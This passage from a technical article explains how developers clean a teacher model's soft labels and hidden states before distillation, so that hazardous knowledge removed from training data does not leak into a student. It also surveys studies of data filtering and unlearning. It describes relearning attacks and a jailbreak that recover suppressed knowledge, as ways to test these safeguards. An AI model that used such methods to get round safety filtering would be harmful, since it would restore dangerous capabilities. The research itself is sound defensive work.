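# Removing hazardous knowledge from a teacher model's outputs and hidden states before distillation

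## What a student model copies from its teacher, and why one would clean it

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to copy another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and the aim is to get most of its ability into a model that costs less to run. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), and developers of language models now use it routinely.

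Many developers remove dangerous material, such as text about biological weapons, from a model's training data. If that model also learns from a teacher trained on the unfiltered data, it may pick up some of the removed knowledge from the teacher's outputs. Sanitization means changing those outputs, or the teacher's hidden states, before the student trains on them.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

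A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary can be large: Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) puts it at 262,000 entries for that family of models. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

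$$p_v = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $v$ is a token, $u$ runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher's input is "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the arithmetic short, its vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
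| a | 1 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 20.1, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 78.4, so Canberra's probability is 54.6 divided by 78.4, or 0.70. A temperature of 2 halves every logit before the exponentials are taken. The order of the tokens stays the same but the distribution flattens, so the unlikely tokens count for more when a student is trained to match it. Hinton's original distillation method used softened targets of this kind.

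### Text, soft labels and hidden states

The simplest thing for a student to copy is the teacher's text. The teacher generates passages, and the student trains on them as it would on any other writing. Each position has one correct token, and the loss there is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the student gave that token. Most recent distillation of language models uses this method, according to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), though matching the teacher's probabilities is also common.

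In logit distillation the target is the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens, the soft label. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) writes for one position as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_v\,(\log p_v - \log q_v)$$

with $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's. Training averages this over all positions. The loss reaches zero only when the two distributions agree on every token, including the ones that nobody wrote.

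Distillation and ordinary text training produce different gradients, which determine which way each logit moves. For both losses, the gradient for a logit is the student's probability minus the target probability, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. Suppose an untrained student gives each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25, and the training sentence is "The capital of Australia is a planned city." Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for "a" and 0 for everything else, so the logit for "a" rises and the logits for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne all fall by the same amount. With the teacher's soft label at temperature 1, the gradient for Canberra is 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45. Canberra's logit rises sharply, Sydney's hardly moves, and the logits for "a" and Melbourne fall, so the student begins to learn that Canberra is the capital even though the sentence does not name it.

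A soft label gives the student all four probabilities at once. A developer could convey the same information through sampled text, but the teacher would have to continue that one phrase many times before the frequencies of its answers settled near 0.70 and 0.26, and hundreds of times before they gave a useful estimate of the 0.01 for Melbourne.

Feature distillation goes further in and trains the student to match the teacher's hidden states. These are the vectors that a model computes for each token at each of its layers on the way to the logits. Teacher and student vectors usually differ in length, so the developer adds a matrix $W$ that projects one onto the other and trains it together with the student:

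$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feat}} = \lVert W h^{S} - h^{T} \rVert^2$$

If the student's state $h^S$ has 2,048 numbers and the teacher's state $h^T$ has 4,096, then $W$ has 4,096 rows and 2,048 columns. The developer discards $W$ after training. Adriana Romero and colleagues proposed matching intermediate layers in 2015, using what they called hint losses. A model uses a hidden state to predict later tokens as well as the next one, so the state can encode a fact that leaves no visible trace in the soft label at the same position.

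### Why developers store only part of the distribution

A developer can run the teacher alongside the student throughout training, which means holding both in memory, or run the teacher once and save its outputs. Saved outputs can be used to train several students, but they take up a lot of storage. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would fill 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3. That vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so the estimate allows one byte per probability.

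The obvious way to store less of the teacher's output is to keep the K most probable tokens and drop the rest. With K = 2, the example above would keep Canberra and Sydney and rescale them to 0.73 and 0.27. Anshumann and colleagues trained students of 300 million parameters from a teacher of 3 billion. With the top 12 tokens, the student ended with a language-modelling loss of 2.87, worse than the 2.81 it reached with no teacher and the 2.75 it reached with full distillation. Truncation inflates the probabilities of the tokens it keeps and sets all the others to zero, so the student becomes overconfident. They instead drew tokens at random in proportion to the teacher's probabilities and stored how often each came up. Averaged over many draws, these counts reproduce the full distribution, and about 12 distinct tokens per position were enough to reach a loss of 2.75.

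Top-K storage and random sampling reduce how much of the teacher's output must be stored, but neither is a safety measure. Top-K storage drops rare tokens regardless of their meaning, and it keeps a dangerous completion whenever the teacher assigns it high probability. Random sampling preserves even the rare tokens on average, which is why it works for distillation.

### Which current models learn from teacher probabilities

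Developers' reports show that logit distillation is widely used. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes distilling the models of Flash size and below, using a sparse approximation of the teacher's distribution to save storage. All the Gemma 3 models also learned from a teacher. For each token, Google DeepMind sampled 256 entries from the teacher's distribution, set the others to zero and renormalized. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes its pre-training as similar to Gemma 3's but doesn't mention distillation, so it is only a reasonable guess that Gemma 4 had a teacher too.

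Outside Google, the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes pre-training on the teacher's top 32 logits. To fix the truncation problem, the loss is split into two terms. One matches the total probability of the top 32 tokens, and the other matches how that probability is divided among them. The smaller models in *Ministral 3* (2026) began as cut-down copies of Mistral Small 3.1, which then served as their teacher for logit distillation.

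Two reports from 2026 use distillation after pre-training to merge specialist models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than ten expert models teach a single student. The student writes its own text, and the loss compares its probabilities with the teachers' over the full vocabulary, using the KL divergence with $p$ and $q$ swapped. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar merger of two teachers, one trained for capability by reinforcement learning and one for safety.

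Hidden-state matching is much rarer in such reports. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a compressed Polish model, deliberately omits it and uses only the KL loss, citing earlier evidence that this is enough when compression removes a moderate number of layers at most. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) lists it as an alternative but also matches only the output layer, for simplicity. DeepSeek's engineers save the teachers' last-layer hidden states, but only because these are far shorter than a vector of more than 100,000 logits. They pass the saved states through the teacher's output layer to rebuild the logits, and the student never has to match the states themselves. Some developers may match hidden states without reporting it, but judging by what has been published, soft labels are the most important channel in current practice.

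### Filtering dangerous text before training

Developers filter pretraining text because knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, and a clever prompt can still draw it out. Unlearning tunes a finished model to suppress a topic, but a little further training on that topic tends to reverse the effect. This weakness is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering is already the standard safeguard in biology. For example, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans.

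In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to score every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed documents above a threshold and pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. They then tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. This removed one third of the unfiltered model's small advantage over guessing. The classifier that did best on synthetic test documents slightly worsened the results when the team added it as a second stage on real ones.

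O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, aimed for resistance to tampering, which is a harder property to achieve. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained two or more suspicious terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining set. On questions that the models had to complete without seeing a list of options, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and the team saw no harm to unrelated abilities. The models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Their one clear weakness was that they could still use a dangerous fact well when given a passage that contained it.

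Dropping a whole document because of a few hazardous words also discards its harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, either replacing them with a placeholder or letting the model read them without training it to predict them. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real hazards. For the largest model, replacing the tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for document filtering. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use at full scale.

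*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) strengthened filtering by adding training steps to remove medical knowledge during pretraining. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

### How an unfiltered teacher puts the knowledge back

Each of these filters inspects only the text, but a soft label also assigns probabilities to tokens that are not in the text. Suppose a developer wanted a model ignorant of Australia's capital and deleted every document that names Canberra. The sentence "The capital of Australia is a planned city" would correctly pass the filter. But a teacher that had read the deleted documents would still give Canberra a probability of 0.70 after "is", and the student would train on that probability. Token-level filtering has the same gap because it works only on tokens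 that occur in the text. With a real hazard, the harmless sentence might come from a microbiology textbook, and the high-probability token might be the name of a particular mutation.

How often this happens depends on the teacher's training data, about which developers publish little. Google DeepMind filtered Gemma 3's pretraining text to reduce unsafe output and distilled every model, but its description of the distillation step does not cover the teacher's training data. Beam's developer trained the safety teacher from its own filtered checkpoint, so the pretraining filter covered that teacher too. The risk is greatest when the teacher predates the filter or comes from another developer.

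How much hazardous knowledge would pass from teacher to student is an open question. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have removed biothreat knowledge, or anything comparably dangerous, from soft labels and then measured what a student learned from them. The closest evidence concerns less dangerous traits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), for instance, a preference for bears passed from one small model to another through the teacher's next-token probabilities. Much of the argument for and against sanitization therefore relies on related research into bias, unlearning and memorization.

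A developer who has to work with an unfiltered teacher can clean the training signal in three ways. The most direct is to edit the soft labels, either by setting the probability of each hazard-linked token (Canberra, in the example) to zero and rescaling the rest, or by rewriting the distribution more thoroughly. For feature distillation, the developer can use concept erasure, which alters the teacher's hidden states so that a chosen class of predictors can no longer recover the hazardous concept from them. The third way is to take the targets from a different teacher on any passage that a classifier flags. This can be a filtered teacher, which was never trained on the hazardous text, or an unlearned one, which was trained on it and then had the knowledge suppressed.

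## What it means for a training signal to be clean

Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide what counts as success. Research on unlearning, copyright and concept erasure offers several standards, and the same training target can meet one but fail another.

A comment on the 2025 forum post *distillation robustifies unlearning* gives the example of a company with data centres in towns Y and Z. The developer wants a student without knowledge of the one in Y, so a filter deletes every sentence that places a data centre there. The harmless sentence "The company's data centre is in Z" stays in the training text. As with Canberra, a teacher trained on the deleted sentences still gives a high probability to both towns after "is in".

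Some invented numbers make this precise. Suppose there are 101 towns: Z and 100 others, one of which is Y.

| Target after "is in" | Y | Z | The other 99 towns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Y deleted, the rest rescaled | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| An ignorant teacher's | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.099 |

Deleting Y leaves a total of 0.55, and dividing by that total turns 0.45 into 0.82 and 0.10 into 0.18. The ignorant teacher is identical to the teacher except that it never learned about Y. Because it was trained only on text about Z, it gives Z a higher probability, 0.90, and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the 100 other towns. Y is one of those towns, so it gets 0.001.

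### Four standards

The lexical standard looks only at listed tokens. The developer draws up a list $B$ of hazard-linked tokens, and a target $q$ passes if it gives them no probability:

$$\sum_{v \in B} q_v = 0$$

With Y as the only entry, the teacher's own target fails and the target with Y deleted passes. The ignorant teacher's target fails by 0.001, which is absurd because that teacher has no hazardous knowledge to remove. A developer can avoid this by allowing a small total, such as 0.01.

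Under the counterfactual standard, the target must equal what an ignorant teacher would give in the same context. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this idea. Their exact version requires the unlearned model to have the same probability distribution as a model retrained without the deleted data. It compares distributions because training is random, so two retrained models will differ slightly. An approximate version allows some chosen distance between the two distributions.

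One way to measure that distance comes from copyright research. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model that never saw a given work. The model is $k$-near access-free if, on every prompt, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most $k$ bits. One of their two measures takes the token (or whole output) whose probability rises most:

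$$\Delta_{\max}(q \,\|\, p) = \max_v \log_2 \frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

No output can then be more than $2^k$ times as likely as under the safe model. In the example, the teacher gives Y 450 times the ignorant teacher's probability, a divergence of 8.8 bits. With Y deleted, the largest ratio is 0.18 to 0.099, or 0.88 bits. Deletion removes most of the divergence, but the target still fails the exact standard because it gives Z a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.90.

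The informational standard requires that the target would have been no different if the secret had been different. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state it for a model's weights. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, a model that had fully unlearned the fact should have come out the same, apart from the randomness of training. For a target $q$ and a secret $S$, the condition is zero mutual information:

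$$I(q; S) = 0$$

The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero only if the two are independent.

Suppose the secret town was equally likely to be Y or another town, W, so that the secret contains one bit of information. The teacher's own target reveals that bit. Deleting the secret town from the target still reveals it, because anyone who inspects the target can see whether Y or W has been set to zero. The ignorant teacher's target is the same in both cases, so it reveals nothing about the secret. Always deleting both Y and W would also hide the secret, since the target would then be 0.82 for Z and 0.18 for others in either case.

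That last target, 0.82, still reveals that the company has a second data centre, though not where it is. If the company had no second site, the teacher would have put about 0.90 on Z, and deleting Y and W would not have changed that. A developer who applies the informational standard therefore has to specify exactly what the targets should not reveal. The standard also has to hold for all the targets together, because two targets can each be independent of a secret and still reveal it jointly, as an encrypted message and its key do.

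Under the outcome standard, a training signal is clean if the student knows no more about the hazard, and relearns it no faster, than a control student trained on filtered text without a teacher. Checking one target cannot show whether the signal meets this standard, because the student learns from millions of others. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found, for instance, that students can pick up memorized facts from soft labels on other examples.

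| Target | Lexical | Counterfactual | Informational | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | Fails | Fails | Fails | Likely to fail |
| Y deleted | Passes | Fails | Fails | Depends on the other targets |
| Y and W deleted | Passes | Fails | Passes on which town, fails on whether there is one | Depends on the other targets |
| An ignorant teacher's | Fails at zero, passes at 0.01 | Passes | Passes | Likely to pass if the student starts from random weights |

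### Why passing one standard does not guarantee another

A target can carry no information about the secret and still be a bad target. If the developer replaced the teacher's prediction with an equal probability for all 101 towns, the student would learn nothing about Y or Z. This target would meet the informational standard but fail the counterfactual one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the same extreme for hidden states, where random vectors erase a concept perfectly but also destroy all other information.

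The reverse can happen when harmless text contains clues. Suppose one retained document mentions that the company's second data centre takes its cooling water from a certain lake, and a geography page lists Y as the only town on that lake. A capable ignorant teacher could combine these facts and give Y a high probability. Its target meets the counterfactual standard by definition, but if the secret had been W, the clue would have pointed to W and the target would have changed too. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by applying their definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

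Even a perfect counterfactual target can fail to produce a clean student. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student trained from random weights to match the same outputs learned Korean at about the English-only model's pace. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* attributes the difference to the bilingual model's starting weights, which already held the structure used for Korean.

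Some students inherit weights from their teacher, as the smaller Ministral 3 models did. Cleaning the targets would not be enough for these students if the teacher's weights held hazardous knowledge.

A nearly clean signal is also a problem, because small divergences can add up. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still let a user copy training data word for word. The user sends a fixed series of prompts and recovers $k$ bits from each answer. A student in distillation receives more information than that user, because it trains on the teacher's predictions in an enormous number of contexts and sees exact probabilities instead of only sampled text.

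A training signal can also pass the outcome standard and fail all the others. If the teacher's uncleaned target for Y appeared once in a trillion tokens, a small student might retain nothing of it. A developer who cares only about that student could accept this, but reusing the saved targets for a larger student or a longer run would be risky because they still contain the information.

### Tests and controls

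Token mass, the total probability on the listed tokens, is the test for the lexical standard. It takes little enough compute to run on every target. It will detect a mask that misses a spelling on the list, but not a description such as "the lakeside town north of Z", because none of the description's tokens are on the list.

For the counterfactual standard, the developer measures how far the cleaned target diverges from a model trained on filtered data, which is the closest available approximation to a teacher that never learned the hazardous knowledge. Apart from the filtering, this model and the original teacher should differ as little as possible. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. They have released the filtered and unfiltered models, which are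 convenient for this comparison. Because training is random, a developer would ideally train two filtered models and use the divergence between them as a baseline. If the cleaned target is no further from either filtered model than they are from each other, this test cannot show any further improvement.

Reporting the comparison in both directions would reveal that Y has been deleted. The maximum-ratio measure above detects only tokens whose probability is too high, so it misses the suspicious zero at Y. The ordinary KL divergence from the cleaned target to the ignorant one also misses it, falling from 3.5 bits to 0.05 when Y is deleted. With the ignorant teacher's distribution placed first, the KL divergence is infinite, because that teacher gives Y some probability and the cleaned target gives it none.

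Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, raise the more basic objection that the retrained model is usually unknown, so nobody can check a claim of closeness to it. They propose a criterion that an auditor can check using only the released model and the original dataset. The objection seems fair for frontier models, where training a filtered teacher at full size would cost about as much as training the original. It has less force in research on small models, where researchers can afford to train this filtered control.

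A probe is a small predictor that a tester trains to read the secret from the target or the hidden state. It is the natural test for the informational standard, but it needs many secrets with known answers, because a probe cannot learn anything from a single secret that never varies. A tester can create these secrets by planting random facts. Deeb and Roger made up names, gave each a random birth year and fine-tuned a model on them, so no year could be inferred from another. A tester could do the same to a teacher, clean its targets, train a probe on some of the names and try it on the rest. This test may be too easy to pass, however, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts from a late round of fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining.

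A successful probe proves that information remains, but a failed probe doesn't prove that it is gone, because a more powerful probe might find it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* points out that a non-linear predictor can recover a concept after linear erasure. Probes are also a poor way to examine a finished student. Deeb and Roger note that probes on an unlearned model's hidden states can fail even when a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards) still extracts the knowledge.

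Relearning attacks test the outcome standard. The tester fine-tunes the student and the control on the same hazardous material and compares how quickly each improves. Lee and colleagues repeat the attack at several learning rates and use the most successful run at each step, since a real attacker would look for the best setting.

Without a control, a rise in accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence that an unlearned model still holds the knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned a model released before a benchmark about fictitious authors existed. They used questions about some of these writers, and the model's accuracy rose on questions about others. The model could not have known those answers beforehand, so it must have learned regularities in how the questions were written. In an unlearned model,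 the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

Attacks that optimize a prompt have a similar flaw. Feng and colleagues optimized a prompt on a model copy that had memorized the WMDP biology questions. Adding this prompt before the same questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, so the prompt itself probably carried answers.

Multiple-choice scores can be misleading even before any attack. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the same biology questions, so they added a test without options. Low scores can also mislead. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question will score near zero, while one that never saw the data may get some answers partly right. A student that scores far below its control may therefore be suppressing the knowledge, which the relearning attack will help to check.

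A distilled student is usually more capable than one trained on text alone, so it might relearn faster even if no hazardous knowledge leaked. A second control would help, namely a student distilled from a filtered teacher on the same text. If the cleaned student also relearns faster than this control, the likely cause is leaked knowledge.

The outcome standard is also only as strict as its control. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models that were trained without viral proteins and then fine-tuned on them. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, recovered its lost performance for about 80 dollars of computing time. A student that matched such a control would fully meet the standard, but anyone who had the removed sequences could still retrain it cheaply.

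### Facts, skills and general ability

The standards are easiest to apply to isolated facts, such as the location of a data centre. Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test for such facts that avoids teaching the answers. They divide the removed facts into five groups, fine-tune the model on four and test it on the fifth. Because the facts are independent, training on 628 of them should not help with the other 157 unless the model still retains those. On facts from pretraining, this fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tried. The test would work just as well on a distilled student.

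A clean signal is harder to define for skills. A student that can multiply gives high probability to a different token after each problem, so no list of tokens can express the skill. The informational standard is also hard to apply, because a skill has no single question with a secret answer. Yoon and colleagues discuss a model that trained on unauthorized examples of mathematical reasoning. After unlearning, it might fail on those exact problems and still solve many similar ones. Under their definition, whether this is acceptable depends on whether a model retrained without the examples could also solve the similar problems. For skills, then, we have to judge cleanness mainly by comparison with a filtered model, and that model may also show some ability. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a model that had never trained on multiplication or division reached about 50% accuracy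 under the strongest attack, according to the forum post.

A model may also be able to work out what it was never taught. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) give an example in *UnUnlearning*. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer who removes "tiger" has to keep "big" and "striped", or the model will lose "zebra" too. A user can then rebuild the concept of a tiger by describing it in a prompt. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem based on rules of inference, such as deducing that p implies r from "p implies q" and "q implies r".

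The counterfactual standard allows these deductions if an ignorant teacher could make them, and the outcome standard allows them if the student makes them no better than its control. The informational standard is stricter and would count them as leaks. To meet it, the developer would also have to remove the harmless premises, which may make up a large part of biology or chemistry.

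## Masking hazard-linked tokens and renormalizing the rest

The simplest way to clean a soft label is to delete the hazard-linked tokens from it. At each position the developer chooses a hazard set $H$, sets the probability of every token in it to zero, and divides the other probabilities by their total so that they sum to one again:

$$\tilde p_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \in H \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_v}{1 - p(H)} & \text{if } v \notin H \end{cases}$$

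Here $p(H)$ is the total probability the teacher assigned to the hazard set. Setting the logits of those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax has the same effect.

In the example of Australia's capital, $H$ contains only Canberra. The exponentials of the other three logits are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the new probabilities are 0.84 for Sydney, 0.11 for "a" and 0.04 for Melbourne. Sydney remains about 20 times as likely as Melbourne because the formula divides both by the same number. The masked label is therefore the teacher's prediction given that the next token is not in $H$, which may be false or harmful. A student that matches this label learns that the capital is Sydney, and with a real hazard the teacher's second choice might be another dangerous option that works nearly as well.

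Renormalizing can also magnify noise. If the teacher assigns the hazard set a probability of 0.99, renormalizing multiplies every other probability by 100, and the student trains on values that are probably among the teacher's least reliable estimates. A developer who stores sampled tokens should mask before sampling. Otherwise, masking would leave only two or three of 256 draws on average at such a position.

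The preserved ratios may contain more information than the developer intends. A teacher computes all its logits by multiplying one hidden state by a fixed output matrix, so the logits depend on one another. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found in seven open-weight teachers that anyone with the output matrix could compute the full distribution, including the deleted part, once the surviving tokens outnumbered the entries in the hidden state. For Qwen3-8B this takes 4,097 of about 152,000 tokens. Masking a short list of tokens leaves far more than that, but a label that stores only 32 tokens has far too few. A student does not have the teacher's matrix, so whether it can still exploit the ratios has to be tested in experiments that zero label entries.

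### Four ways to train on a masked label

The student's gradient depends on both the masked target and how the loss treats the student's probabilities for the masked tokens $H$. A developer can skip the whole position, exclude $H$ from both the teacher's and the student's softmax, train the student towards zero on $H$, or spread the removed probability evenly over the other tokens.

The table shows the gradient for each logit when the student starts with 0.25 on every token. A negative number means the logit rises.

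| Treatment | Canberra | Sydney | a | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | −0.45 | −0.01 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Skip the position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclude from both softmaxes | 0 | −0.51 | +0.22 | +0.29 |
| Train towards zero | +0.25 | −0.59 | +0.14 | +0.21 |
| Spread evenly | +0.25 | −0.24 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Skipping the position is the bluntest choice, because the student learns nothing from the teacher there, not even that a city name would fit. The student still reads the surrounding text and can learn from it at later positions. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested this with ordinary text training in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued pretraining a billion-parameter model on data that included toxic Reddit posts, but skipped the loss on sentences that a classifier scored as toxic or possibly toxic. The model wrote much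 less toxic text than one trained normally on the same posts, yet probes on its hidden states were better at recognizing toxic comments. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses the same effect to make a model respond to a marker token without learning to write it. Wang and colleagues wanted their model to understand toxicity, but a developer removing hazardous knowledge does not want the student to understand the hazardous material. This risk is smaller if a filter has already removed the hazardous passages from the text.

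Exclusion keeps the harmless part of the label. It rescales the student's probabilities, like the teacher's, over the surviving tokens, $\tilde q_v = q_v / (1 - q(H))$, and the gradient is $\tilde q_v - \tilde p_v$ for each surviving token and zero for each token in $H$. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that a loss of this kind depends only on the ratios among the surviving tokens' probabilities. In one of their examples, a student's total probability on the excluded tokens rises from 0.20 to 0.60 while the loss stays at zero. They regard this as a defect of top-K distillation, where the excluded tokens are the improbable ones. In sanitization it is an advantage, because the label doesn't directly train the student on how likely the hazardous tokens are.

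A logit with zero gradient can still change, though, because all the student's logits come from one hidden state. Raising the logit for "Sydney" may also move the one for "Canberra". Khanbayov and Kurban trained a student on the teacher's top 256 tokens, and it ended with 0.078 of its probability outside that set, compared with 0.022 for the teacher. When they added an ordinary text loss, the student's figure fell to 0.054. This combination looks attractive for sanitization too. The text loss would train the student on "Canberra" exactly as it would train a model without a teacher, while the masked label would supply the rest of the training signal.

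Training towards zero is what happens if the developer puts the masked target into the usual KL loss and changes nothing else. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, split this loss into two parts for image classes, and the same algebra gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \tilde q) - \log\bigl(1 - q(H)\bigr)$$

The first term is the exclusion loss. The second penalizes any probability the student gives to $H$, and it has the same form as the "unlikelihood" loss that Wang and colleagues tried as an alternative to skipping.

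This penalty can itself reveal the masked answer. Suppose the developer masks "Canberra" only where the teacher gives it a probability above 0.1. Its target probability is then zero after "The capital of Australia is", but stays at the teacher's small value, say 0.0001, after "The capital of France is". A student that fits both targets avoids "Canberra" where it is the right answer, so someone with a list of Australian cities could find the capital by checking which one the student avoids. Masking the word everywhere would remove this contrast, but the student would also lose every harmless use of it.

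The trace is derived from the loss, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. It may be weak in practice, because the gradient for a masked token equals the student's probability for that token. For a new student with equal probabilities on 128,000 tokens, that is only 0.000008. The gradient becomes large once the student has learned that an Australian city belongs there, and it then singles out the one city the teacher would have named.

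Spreading the removed probability evenly across the remaining tokens produces a worse target. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each would gain about 0.000005, and together these gains would put 70% of the student's probability on tokens that mostly make no sense in the sentence. The amount of probability on senseless tokens would also reveal how much the developer had removed.

*Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) sets the unwanted token's probability to one divided by the vocabulary size, instead of zero, and rescales the other probabilities proportionally. On 100 samples of news text, its targets were closer to a retrained model's outputs than were the targets of a rival method that lowers the token's logit by a tuned amount. But Unilogit builds each target from the current state of the model being unlearned, and the targets improved as unlearning went on. Saved labels from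 a frozen teacher would not improve. The uniform value is also much lower than the probability an ignorant teacher would give a plausible city, so some of the gap would remain.

Some developers, including DeepSeek, swap $p$ and $q$ in the KL divergence. An exact zero in the target then makes the loss infinite whenever the student gives that token any probability. Exclusion avoids this problem, and *ResOPD* (2026) confirms that the gradient for excluded tokens is zero in this form too. Leaving the hazardous terms out of the swapped loss without rescaling the student's probabilities would be a serious mistake. *ResOPD* shows that this favours a student with about 63% of its probability on the omitted tokens, which here would be the hazardous ones.

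### Class masking in image models and continual learning

The best evidence that masked targets can suppress knowledge comes from image classifiers, where the hazard set is a single class. Zhou and colleagues took a trained classifier, masked the unwanted class in its predictions for images of that class, and trained a copy to match the result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy on the unwanted class fell from 97% to zero. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 95.0%, compared with 95.2% for a model retrained without the unwanted class.

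Their ablations support both halves of the formula. When they kept a quarter of the unwanted class's probability, the model still recognized 37% of that class's images, and when they kept half, it recognized 77%. When they flattened the other probabilities with a temperature of 10, accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 30%, which is further evidence against spreading probability evenly. In a related task that labels each part of an image, a model retrained without dogs labelled them as cats or cows, and the masked model did much the same. The teacher's second most probable class can therefore be a fair approximation of what a model trained without the unwanted class would predict.

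These results don't establish that the knowledge is gone, since a classifier that merely suppresses a class also scores zero on it. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) draws this distinction. Its method is for continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, and also handles requests to delete earlier data. Before distilling from a frozen copy of the old model, it sets the logits of forgotten classes to minus infinity. The paper points out that this removes the classes from the output, but because they influenced the teacher's training, they still affect its preferences among the other classes.

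To remove the deleted data's influence, Vahedifar and colleagues first reset the weights that matter only for that data. They then adjust the weights that matter for both deleted and retained data to worsen performance on the deleted examples. Masked distillation follows as a repair and uses only retained examples, so the old model never supplies a target for a deleted one. This repair trains the student towards zero on forgotten classes, whereas later training on new tasks excludes those classes from both softmaxes.

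Their weakest result comes from deleting a subclass, which is one kind of object within a broader category. The deleted images share a label with images the model must keep, so the developer has no separate class to mask. On CIFAR-100, the model still classified 50% or 74% of the deleted images correctly, depending on its architecture, compared with about 24% for a retrained model. Hazardous text often poses the same problem because it is made of words the student needs elsewhere.

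### Masking tokens or conditioning whole sequences

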